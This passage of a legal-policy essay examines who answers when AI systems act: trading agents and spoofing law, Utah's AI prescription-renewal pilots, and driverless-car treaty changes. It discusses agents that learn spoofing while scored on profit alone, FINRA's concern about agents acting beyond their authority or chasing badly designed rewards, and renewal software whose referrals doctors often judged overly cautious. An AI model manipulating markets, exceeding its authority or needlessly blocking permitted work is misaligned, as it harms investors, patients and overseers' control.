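Prosecutors have often proved intent from the design of a program. In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the high-frequency trader Michael Coscia under the spoofing provision, in what Columbia Law School's securities blog called a case of first impression. Coscia had hired a programmer to write software that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. It cancelled the large orders if they began to fill. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to pump the market. On one exchange about 36% of the small orders were filled, compared with less than 0.1% of the large ones. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

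That proof requires a person who specified the cancellations, but the firm in the example specified only a goal, as in the variant of *Quoine* where nobody had chosen the price. Figures like Coscia's would show what the firm's agent does, but not that anyone intended it.

The firm's legal position gets worse with time, because if an employee notices the pattern and lets the agent carry on, prosecutors can point to a person who knew what the next order was for. But a single person may need to have all of that knowledge. Goodwin (2026) reports that a federal jury in Texas cleared Exxon Mobil and three former officers of securities fraud after the judge told it that it could not find corporate scienter by combining what different employees knew. That instruction does not bind other courts, but if they take the same view, a firm may escape liability when its developer knows that the agent can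 cancel orders freely and only a compliance clerk has seen how often it does.

Many agents now write out their reasoning, and a prosecutor might want to use a line such as "place a large order, then withdraw it" as proof of intent. The line would be weak evidence even of what drove the agent. Tran and Yu found that most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Such a log matters mainly because a human may have read it.

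Under Rule 10b-5, recklessness can often substitute for intent. A firm that lets a learning agent place and cancel orders, scores it on profit alone and never checks for manipulation is taking a risk that researchers have described in print since at least 2022. Each new experiment makes that risk harder to call remote. Recklessness does not satisfy the spoofing provision, but LexBlog points to a separate CFTC rule, 180.1, that bans manipulative schemes whether intentional or reckless. Negligence is enough for some SEC cases, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v SEC* (1980) for parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. The defence lawyer's argument succeeds for a firm that tested its agent thoroughly and watched it closely, because that firm is neither reckless nor negligent.

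Regulators can also charge a firm with failing to supervise. Under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Exchange Act, the SEC can discipline a broker that failed reasonably to supervise "another person" who broke the law. If software alone produced the trading pattern, there may be no such person. CFTC Rule 166.3 avoids this problem. It requires firms to supervise the handling of their accounts diligently, and the CFTC treats a lapse as a violation even if there was no other violation.

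Federal enforcers have said that existing law is adequate, according to Peterson and Nolette (2025), who question that view in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, especially for criminal cases. Gary Gensler gave the fullest version of the optimistic view in a 2024 speech at Yale Law School, while chairing the SEC. He reasoned that someone who programs a model to defraud people has committed fraud, and that someone who recklessly ignores a model's foreseeable risks is also liable. He expected the courts to work out how to treat harm that no one could have predicted. Gensler's view is mostly right for firms that regulators already supervise. Hall's case for legislation is more persuasive for unpredictable harms and for unregulated people who trade through agents.

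### The EU's test of effects

EU law avoids much of this difficulty because purpose is not part of its main definition of manipulation. Under article 12(1)(a) of the Market Abuse Regulation, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Securing a price at an abnormal or artificial level also counts. The only defence is to prove both a legitimate reason and conformity with a market practice the regulator has accepted. Article 12(2)(c) expressly applies the test to algorithms that place and cancel orders. "Person" includes companies, so a regulator could penalise the firm in the example without finding a guilty human.

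Other parts of the Regulation do consider a person's state of mind. Spreading false information is manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. If Byrd's program had posted on a real network, a regulator relying on that provision would have had to ask what the program's owner ought to have known. Article 12(1)(b) covers trades that use a fictitious device or other deception, and it is hard to see how there could be deception without someone to do the deceiving. A separate directive on criminal penalties does not require member states to punish manipulation unless it is serious and intentional.

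| Provision | State of mind | Could it reach spoofing that an agent learned by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | Intent, or recklessness in the appeals courts | Yes, if someone at the firm was at least reckless |
| US spoofing ban for futures | Intent to cancel | Only if someone designed the pattern or knowingly let it continue |
| US Securities Act, section 17(a)(3) | Negligence | Possibly, in a case that the SEC brings |
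| EU Market Abuse Regulation, article 12(1)(a) | None | Yes, against the firm |
| EU directive on criminal penalties | Intent | Not under the minimum that it sets |

A test based on effects could make honest traders liable, because their cancelled orders can also mislead others. The US intent requirement protects these traders, and Congress would have to protect them another way if it dropped that requirement for AI agents.

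### Moving the duty from the trade to the system

A person cannot approve each order when a computer sends one every few milliseconds. Regulators accepted this years before anyone traded with language models, so they placed duties on the firms that build and connect the trading systems.

The main US example is the SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Before it, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to apply automatic controls before orders reach it. The controls must keep out unauthorised users and block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. It must also review them every year, and its chief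 executive must certify them.

The events at Knight Capital show why the rule exists and how it applies when no individual is to blame. On 1 August 2012 Knight, then one of the largest traders of US shares, started using new software to route customers' orders. A technician had copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software activated it. The old code was designed to send out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005, so the code did not stop. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it lost more than $460 million.

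People were on duty throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the fault spread to those servers too.

In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left the firm. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop the orders. The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant harm, or even which employee was most to blame, so the result would have been the same if an AI agent had sent the orders.

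Spoofing by an agent would be much harder to catch this way, because each order may be an ordinary size at an ordinary price. The offence lies in the pattern of orders, which a firm finds through surveillance afterwards. Knight's loss was nearly forty times its penalty, which gave every trading firm a financial reason to avoid the same mistake. A manipulative agent, by contrast, makes money, so its owner may have little incentive to find out how.

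The EU's rules go into more detail about people. Article 17 of the MiFID II directive requires firms that use algorithms to have effective risk controls and to test and monitor their systems. A Commission regulation that has applied since 2018 sets out how:

- Someone whom senior management has designated must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.
- Firms must test algorithms away from the live market and then introduce them within preset limits.
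- A kill function must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every trading venue.
- The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut down until a designated employee restarts it.

The last of these would probably have stopped Knight's old code long before the 45 minutes were up. Under this scheme, the human controller stops the system and decides when it may start again, which is a smaller job than a trader once had. The testing duty fits AI agents less well. Firms must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, but testing gives only limited assurance about a model that may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

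### When the strategy comes from a bought model

A US rule from 2016 is meant to keep a qualified human behind each trading algorithm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, had long required traders to pass an examination and register, but the developers who wrote their algorithms often did neither. In April of that year, the SEC (2016) approved a FINRA rule extending the requirement to staff primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and to those who supervise that work day to day. FINRA announced the rule in Regulatory Notice 16-21. A lead developer must register, but a junior member of the team usually doesn't have to. FINRA hoped that developers who knew securities rules would write fewer algorithms that broke them.

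Suppose a brokerage buys access to a general-purpose language model. An employee instructs it to buy 200,000 shares by the close with as little effect on the price as possible, and the model decides which orders to send. The registration rule does not apply to the engineers who trained the model, because they did not design a trading strategy and do not work for the brokerage.

The employee who wrote the instruction is a better candidate for the developer. Under the SEC's order, when a firm has an outsider build an algorithm to its specification, the employee who directs the work must register. Writing a detailed prompt seems similar to directing that work. If the firm uses a product without modifying it, the firm may have no employee who counts as the developer, but whoever monitors the product's performance must still register. In every case, the firm is responsible for the algorithm's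 activities.

The rule therefore always results in a registered human, but perhaps not the one FINRA intended. FINRA wanted at least one person, or several together, to understand both the strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether it would comply with the law. The employee knows what the prompt asked for, but probably nobody at the brokerage could explain how the model turns it into orders.

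Model updates make this worse. FINRA generally treats any code change that affects an algorithm's logic as a significant modification, which a registered person must make or supervise. Changing the index that a strategy follows counts, but switching data suppliers does not. A new version of the model could change the strategy far more than a new index would, yet the rule does not cover the company that makes the change. A brokerage could deal with this by requiring a fixed version in its contract and having a registered employee test each replacement. The EU's rules push firms in that direction. Under them, a firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys, must know enough about it to comply, and needs its designated person to approve substantial updates.

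### Agents in customers' hands

These duties fall on firms and their staff, not on retail customers. Robinhood launched its agentic trading service on 27 May 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). Customers connect an outside company's agent to a separate account and can let it trade without approving each order. The agent can spend only what the customer puts in that account, though it can see the details of the customer's other accounts. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and make the customer bear all risk for its trades.

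A clause like that can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, but it cannot establish that the customer intended to manipulate the market. An owner whose agent starts spoofing may not know what spoofing is, and has no duty to register, test the agent or run surveillance. A broker that sends the orders to an exchange must still apply the market access controls, but these were never good at detecting spoofing.

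On 23 June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about these services (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. The questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether similar agents might all trade the same way at once, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. The members also urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

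FINRA has moved faster, though only with guidance. Its 2026 oversight report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) interprets the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight where firms use generative AI. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, names as main concerns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, leave reasoning that is hard to audit, or pursue a badly designed reward at investors' expense. Ruppert also named trade execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore. The post created no new requirements, and FINRA regards its existing rules as technology neutral.

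By the time FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report's suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A brokerage can follow that advice for its own agents, but the purpose of Robinhood's service is to give customers' agents access to trading.

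## Professional judgement in medical orders

Medical law has mostly left the main duties with the person who signs an order, whereas trading regulators moved them from the person who places an order to the firm that runs the system. The person who signs a medical order needs a licence, and the law relies on their judgement even when the decision takes ten seconds.

A medical order is an instruction about a patient that other people carry out, such as a prescription, a request for a scan or a direction to start a drip. It often makes legal an act that would otherwise be a crime, such as handing over a month's supply of blood thinners. Advice, such as a chatbot's suggestion to rest a sore knee, has no such effect and leaves the decision to the user. A diagnosis is a conclusion about what is wrong with somebody, and it changes nothing until someone acts on it. An insurer's decision determines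 who pays, so a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a scan can still have it if they can afford it.

Doctronic, a US company, runs a chatbot that discusses symptoms with patients. The chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company asked Utah to let its software renew prescriptions, according to the application attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic needed the state's permission for the renewals but not for the chats, because a renewal is a medical order.

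### Who must sign

The main US federal rule on prescriptions is section 353(b) of title 21 of the US Code. It covers drugs that are safe to use only under the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A pharmacist may dispense them only on such a practitioner's prescription, or as a refill that the prescriber authorised. Dispensing without a valid prescription counts as misbranding the drug, which prosecutors can charge as a misdemeanour without proving intent. Congress left the states to decide whom to license, and the section does not expressly require a human being. A state that licensed software could at least argue that it had created a new kind of practitioner.

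That argument would fail for controlled drugs such as opioids. Under 21 CFR 1306.03, only an "individual practitioner" with a state licence and, in most cases, a federal registration may issue the prescription. An employee or agent may pass it to the pharmacy (Lexaris), but the Drug Enforcement Administration stated in 2010 that the practitioner cannot delegate the decision to prescribe. Under § 1306.04, the practitioner must also have a legitimate medical purpose and act in the usual course of professional practice (eCFR, current to August 2026). The pharmacist bears a "corresponding responsibility" (FindLaw).

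A licence does not protect a doctor who breaks these rules. In *United States v Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a registered doctor who had charged for methadone prescriptions by the number of pills. In *Ruan v United States* (2022), it held that prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. The controlled-drug rules therefore depend on the doctor's qualification and, in criminal cases, on the doctor's state of mind.

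To take part in Medicare, hospitals must follow 42 CFR 482.24, which requires the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate every order, electronically if they choose. Under 42 CFR 410.32, Medicare generally pays for a diagnostic test only if the doctor treating the patient ordered it and will use the result. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other professionals can also order tests within the limits of their licences. This rule doesn't prohibit software from ordering a blood test, but few laboratories would want to run tests that Medicare won't pay for.

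European law is more explicit about who may prescribe. Under the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012, an "appropriate practitioner", meaning a member of one of the listed professions, must issue and sign each prescription. A 2011 EU directive on cross-border healthcare requires member states to recognise one another's prescriptions if the prescriber belongs to a regulated health profession and is entitled to issue them. Software cannot qualify under either law without new legislation, however well it performs.

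### What a licence does that accuracy cannot

When Utah announced its deal with Doctronic, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also "about judgment, context, and accountability". US states try to secure all three through medical licensing.

Medical licensing first screens for competence. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, traces the modern system to the 1910 Flexner Report, a survey that exposed how uneven American medical schools were. States now rely on common national standards for training and examinations. The licence also brings duties. A doctor who takes on a patient owes that patient a professional standard of care, and the licensing board can enforce rules on conduct even if the patient never sues. The board can also suspend or revoke the licence, which takes away the doctor's livelihood.

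Accuracy bears mainly on the first of these, and software is now accurate enough to take seriously. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

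These results weaken the claim that only a human can work out what to ask, because the system had to do that itself. But nobody drew blood, and no patient could react badly to a drug. If the 80% accuracy carried over to a real emergency department, one patient in five would still get the wrong diagnosis. The study does not address whether anyone would owe those patients an explanation or compensation, and a higher score would reduce their number without answering that question.

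A state could withdraw permission from every copy of a software system on the same day, but it cannot revoke every careless doctor's licence at once. It might hesitate if half the state's patients had come to depend on that system for their medication. The threat of revocation also falls on the company rather than the software.

### Orders that nobody decides individually

Doctors stopped deciding every order personally long before AI. A standing order is an instruction that a doctor signs in advance for any patient who meets certain criteria. The hospital rule on signatures, 42 CFR 482.24, permits standing orders if they follow national evidence-based guidelines and the medical staff and nursing and pharmacy leaders approve and regularly review them. A practitioner must still sign the order in each patient's record, but a nurse may already have acted on it.

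Some standing orders are much broader. In 2015 Rachel Levine, then Pennsylvania's physician general, signed one for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It served as a prescription for anyone in the state, though Levine had examined almost none of the people it covered.

Governments have also let more kinds of professionals prescribe. Nurse practitioners can prescribe in every US state, and in more than half of them without a doctor's involvement. Idaho lets pharmacists prescribe for some minor conditions and for conditions that need no new diagnosis. In the UK, qualified nurses and pharmacists have prescribed independently since 2006. UK "patient group directions" also let named professionals supply a medicine to a defined group of patients without individual prescriptions.

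Nurse and pharmacist prescribing is a weak precedent for AI, because each extension of prescribing power went to people who had passed exams and could lose their licences. Standing orders are a closer precedent. A doctor might sign a rule that renews a blood pressure tablet for any adult whose last reading was below a set figure, and software could apply that rule without exercising judgement. A language model that weighs a patient's typed answers does exercise something like judgement, and no doctor has approved how it weighs them. The difference is similar to the one in *Quoine* between a price fixed by a programmer and a price generated by a model. Standing orders also usually leave a trained person at the bedside who can notice if the patient looks grey.

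### Bills that would license software

The Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, would settle the federal question by allowing an AI system to count as a "practitioner licensed by law" under section 353(b). A state statute would have to authorise the system to prescribe the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to have approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after an earlier version in 2023. The bill has no rules on liability or discipline.

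The bill was still in committee when Bressman wrote in April 2026, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Even if it passed, no chatbot would qualify yet. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that an FDA spokesperson confirmed the agency had authorised none.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a model state law that would license the company behind the software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) examines the September 2026 version. A licensed company could diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case, and would have a "provider–patient relationship" with anyone who relied on the service. The licence would be provisional for two years, after which the company would have to perform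 at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

As written, this draft covers duty and revocation better than H.R. 238 does. Its screening is much weaker, because the company automatically gets its provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state fails to decide within 90 days. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

### Utah's experiment

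Utah allowed the service under a 2024 statute, without changing its prescribing law. The statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign an agreement that adjusts how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited time. The regulator of the industry concerned must also sign, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

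The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the terms. It made a similar promise to any Doctronic doctor who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The state thus expected prescriptions to carry a doctor's name even when the doctor had not made the decision.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and two blood thinners. It excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and any change of treatment. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors check with blood tests. Utah has since removed at least one drug, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it has removed several, including one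 for irregular heartbeats.

Review by doctors tapers off in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, and patient numbers alone are not enough.

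On 4 November 2026, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. The agreement's original 12 months had ended in October, but it allows one extension of up to a year, which the state has presumably granted.

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The software sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written about three months into the pilot, recorded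 no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user acting in bad faith might exploit.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never learn of it and so agree with the software anyway. Utah has started an independent evaluation. At launch, the state told reporters that the software matched doctors in more than 99% of cases (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026)). Doctronic's application has a similar figure, 99.2%, but it comes from the treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals.

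Utah has approved other companies too. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI. Legion's pilot covers renewals of mental health drugs. Nolla's pilot, for acne, is the first to cover initial prescriptions, and doctors must review every case (WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)).

### One renewal, step by step

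Denise lives in a small Utah town and takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her prescription has run out, and her doctor has no appointments for three weeks. On Doctronic's website, she uploads a selfie and photos of her ID and pill bottle. The software searches a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription than the one on the bottle. It asks about her dose, her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and any new symptoms, and decides whether to renew the prescription.

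The table shows where the law requires a person, first under the doctor's review that applies today and then under the agreement's plan for phase three.

| Step | What the law requires | Phase one | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise agrees to use an AI service | Her acknowledgement, under the agreement | Denise | Denise |
| History | A telehealth provider who documents her history and symptoms, under Utah law | Software, which the agreement treats as complying | Same |
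| Decision to renew | A licensed prescriber, under Utah law and section 353(b) | A doctor licensed in Utah | Software; Utah has waived enforcement of its own law only |
| Name on the prescription | A prescriber | The doctor who approved it | A doctor who may never have seen the request |
| Dispensing | A licensed pharmacist | The pharmacist | The pharmacist, who knows that an AI approved it |
| Answering for harm | Someone to sue or discipline | The doctor and Doctronic | Doctronic in court; the Division will not discipline the named doctor |

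The decision to renew is the weakest point in phase three. The agreement leaves federal law in place, so the pharmacist will need a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and it is doubtful that a prescription counts as a doctor's when the doctor contributed only a name. The pharmacist bears much of that risk, because section 353(b) governs dispensing. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* adds that if a patient wants to transfer the prescription to another state, the pharmacy there may not know whether to honour it. Bressman points out that the software also appears to meet the FDA's definition of a medical device. Doctronic and Utah answer that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

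Now suppose Denise's last blood test showed high potassium, which lisinopril can make worse. A doctor with her chart would see the result. The software asks whether she has had her tests, and she truthfully says yes. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the software with ordinary renewals by clinicians, who often have incomplete records themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

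If the renewal puts Denise in hospital, she can sue Doctronic, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy for people the software harms, but it is less certain what she would have to prove. The doctor who signs is normally responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI carries the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide. The agreement requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state agencies and to have adequate "financial resources", but not to carry insurance. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind.

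### States that insist on a human

Other states have been writing requirements for human involvement into new laws. Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative help but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026.

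Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers deciding whether to pay for a treatment may use AI to review whether it is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may decide whether the treatment is medically necessary.

California and Utah are both stricter about refusals than approvals, though their approaches look opposite. In Utah, Doctronic's software may eventually approve a prescription renewal alone, but it must send doubtful cases to a doctor. California's express ban covers only decisions that go against the patient. Being stricter about refusals makes good sense for insurers, because a mistaken approval costs them money while a mistaken refusal can harm a patient's health. It makes less sense for prescriptions, where a mistaken approval can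 also kill the patient.

### Should an AI be allowed to sign?

Supporters first argue that the software improves access to care. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their tablets. Doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, according to the application, so the actual alternative to the software may be a tired clinician clicking through a queue at the end of the day. The software asks its questions every time, at any hour, and logs each step.

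The benefit may be smaller than this suggests. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty obtaining it, but that figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, Gerke and colleagues ask whether the pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

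Doctors object mainly on safety grounds. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months, and that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

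That reply does not cover the later phases. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between software and doctors does not by itself establish safety, and asked for independent evidence on missed problems, wrong approvals and wrong denials. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. The numbers so far support its caution. About 30 of every 1,000 renewals the software recommended were ones that neither reviewing doctor would have accepted on the information available. A 10% sample would pick up roughly three of those, after the patients had received their drugs.

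The board's description of refills is closer to good practice than to what busy clinics do, so it is a weak reason to bar software from renewing prescriptions altogether. The College's demand for evidence is a stronger objection, and Utah could meet it by comparing outcomes for patients whose renewals come from the software with those of similar patients under ordinary care. If patients did as well with the software, there would be a reasonable case for letting it authorise low-risk renewals.

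Someone would still have to take over the duties that came with the doctor's signature. The Cicero draft gives them to a licensed company, which would be workable if the state examined the company first. Utah can cancel Doctronic's permission at any time, but in phase three Doctronic's prescriptions would carry the name of a doctor who had made no decision and whom the state had promised not to discipline.

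## The driver in road traffic law

Traffic law has traditionally required a person to be in charge of a vehicle for the whole journey. The Geneva Convention on Road Traffic of 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. The Vienna Convention of 1968 repeats this almost word for word, but only for moving vehicles.

Both conventions bind states, which apply them through their own traffic laws. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith counted 133 member states in 2020. Of these, 52 had joined only the Geneva Convention, 34 only the Vienna Convention and 47 both. The United States belongs only to the Geneva Convention, and the United Kingdom belongs to both.

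### What a driver does

The conventions could use the single word "driver" because one person did the whole job, which has at least six parts:

- steering, braking and accelerating
- watching the road
- obeying signals and other traffic rules
- looking after passengers, for instance by checking that children wear seat belts
- helping after a crash
- paying the fine for breaking a rule

Software can take over the first three duties, which are what engineers usually mean by driving. The last three are harder to hand over. A car can unlock its doors and call an ambulance, but it can't calm a frightened child or stop someone's bleeding. It can't pay a fine either, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. A country that allows driverless cars therefore has to give these duties to somebody else or drop them.

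### The 2016 change for assisted driving

The first dispute among governments was over whether the person in the driver's seat was still "able to control" a car that could brake and stay in lane by itself, as some cars could by the early 2010s. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both conventions, had been discussing automation since 2001. In June 2013 the international carmakers' association proposed new wording for the Vienna Convention, similar to a German proposal, and a UN meeting asked both proposers to submit a joint text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013).

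The resulting amendment took effect in March 2016. It added paragraph 5 bis to article 8, which deems a system that influences how a vehicle drives to comply with the control requirement if the system meets international vehicle standards or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment left all six duties with the driver, who now had more help with the first three.

### Article 34 bis

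A car with nobody at the wheel raised the more basic problem that it might have no driver at all. In 2020 eight countries, including France, Russia and Sweden, submitted the text that became article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention. Under UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that meets two conditions:

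1. The system complies with the country's technical rules for vehicles and with any international vehicle standards that apply there.
2. It complies with the country's laws on how people may operate such vehicles.

An automated driving system is one that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle for a sustained period. Dynamic control means doing everything needed to move the vehicle in real time, including steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, reacting to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A system that only keeps the car in its lane does not qualify and remains under the 2016 paragraph.

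The article applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets. A driverless lorry that complies with Swedish law benefits from the article in Norway only if it also meets Norwegian rules, and Sweden's approval doesn't oblige Norway to admit it. According to the explanatory memorandum published with the proposal, this limit protects countries from having to allow automated driving, or act against it, merely because another country allows it.

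The definition of dynamic control covers roughly the first three duties on the list. Article 34 bis does not assign the other duties to anyone. For example, Article 31 of the Convention still requires "every driver" involved in an accident to stop, and to notify the police if somebody is hurt. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* says that Article 34 bis leaves each country to ensure, through its own law, that someone fulfils the duties a driver would normally have.

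### How silence counted as acceptance

Treaty amendments often fail because dozens of parliaments have to approve them. Amending the Geneva Convention takes positive acceptance by two-thirds of its members, and no amendment has ever achieved that. The Vienna Convention reverses the burden:

1. The UN Secretary-General sends the proposed amendment to every member.
2. Members have 12 months to reject it or to ask for a conference.
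3. If fewer than a third do either, the amendment counts as accepted.
4. It takes effect six months later, except for members that objected.

The Secretary-General circulated article 34 bis on 14 January 2021. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the official treaty record, lists only four governments that expressly accepted the amendment: Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The Convention had about 85 members at the time, so nearly 30 would have had to object to block it. The UN announced on 21 January 2022 that the amendment had been accepted, and it took effect on 14 July 2022.

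The procedure allowed a rule more than 50 years old to change in 18 months, but it also meant that most members never took a recorded position on whether a car needs a driver. That matters less because article 34 bis has no effect in a country that doesn't write rules for automated driving.

### Could the old words have been enough?

Some governments thought the amendment unnecessary. Smith describes three ways in which members of the Global Forum interpreted the original requirement:

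- Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated vehicles have none.
- A human who controls the vehicle strategically, by choosing the destination or telling it to stop, is also a driver, so every automated vehicle can have one.
- The conventions never contemplated automated driving, so the requirement does not apply to it.

Countries with civil law systems that had joined the Vienna Convention and copied its wording into national law tended to prefer the strict interpretation. Common law countries that relied on the Geneva Convention tended to prefer one of the other interpretations. Smith suggests that practical considerations influenced both groups, since governments became more interested in an interpretation once they saw a workable procedure that depended on it. Countries that could easily amend their treaty had less need to interpret it flexibly.

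The UK was in the flexible group. The Department for Transport argued that both conventions already left enough room for automated vehicles, and that for the UK the amendment only clarified the position. Subsequent practice also helped this group, because what a treaty's members do can influence how lawyers interpret it. As more countries allow driverless cars and the others don't object, it becomes harder to argue that the treaty forbids them.

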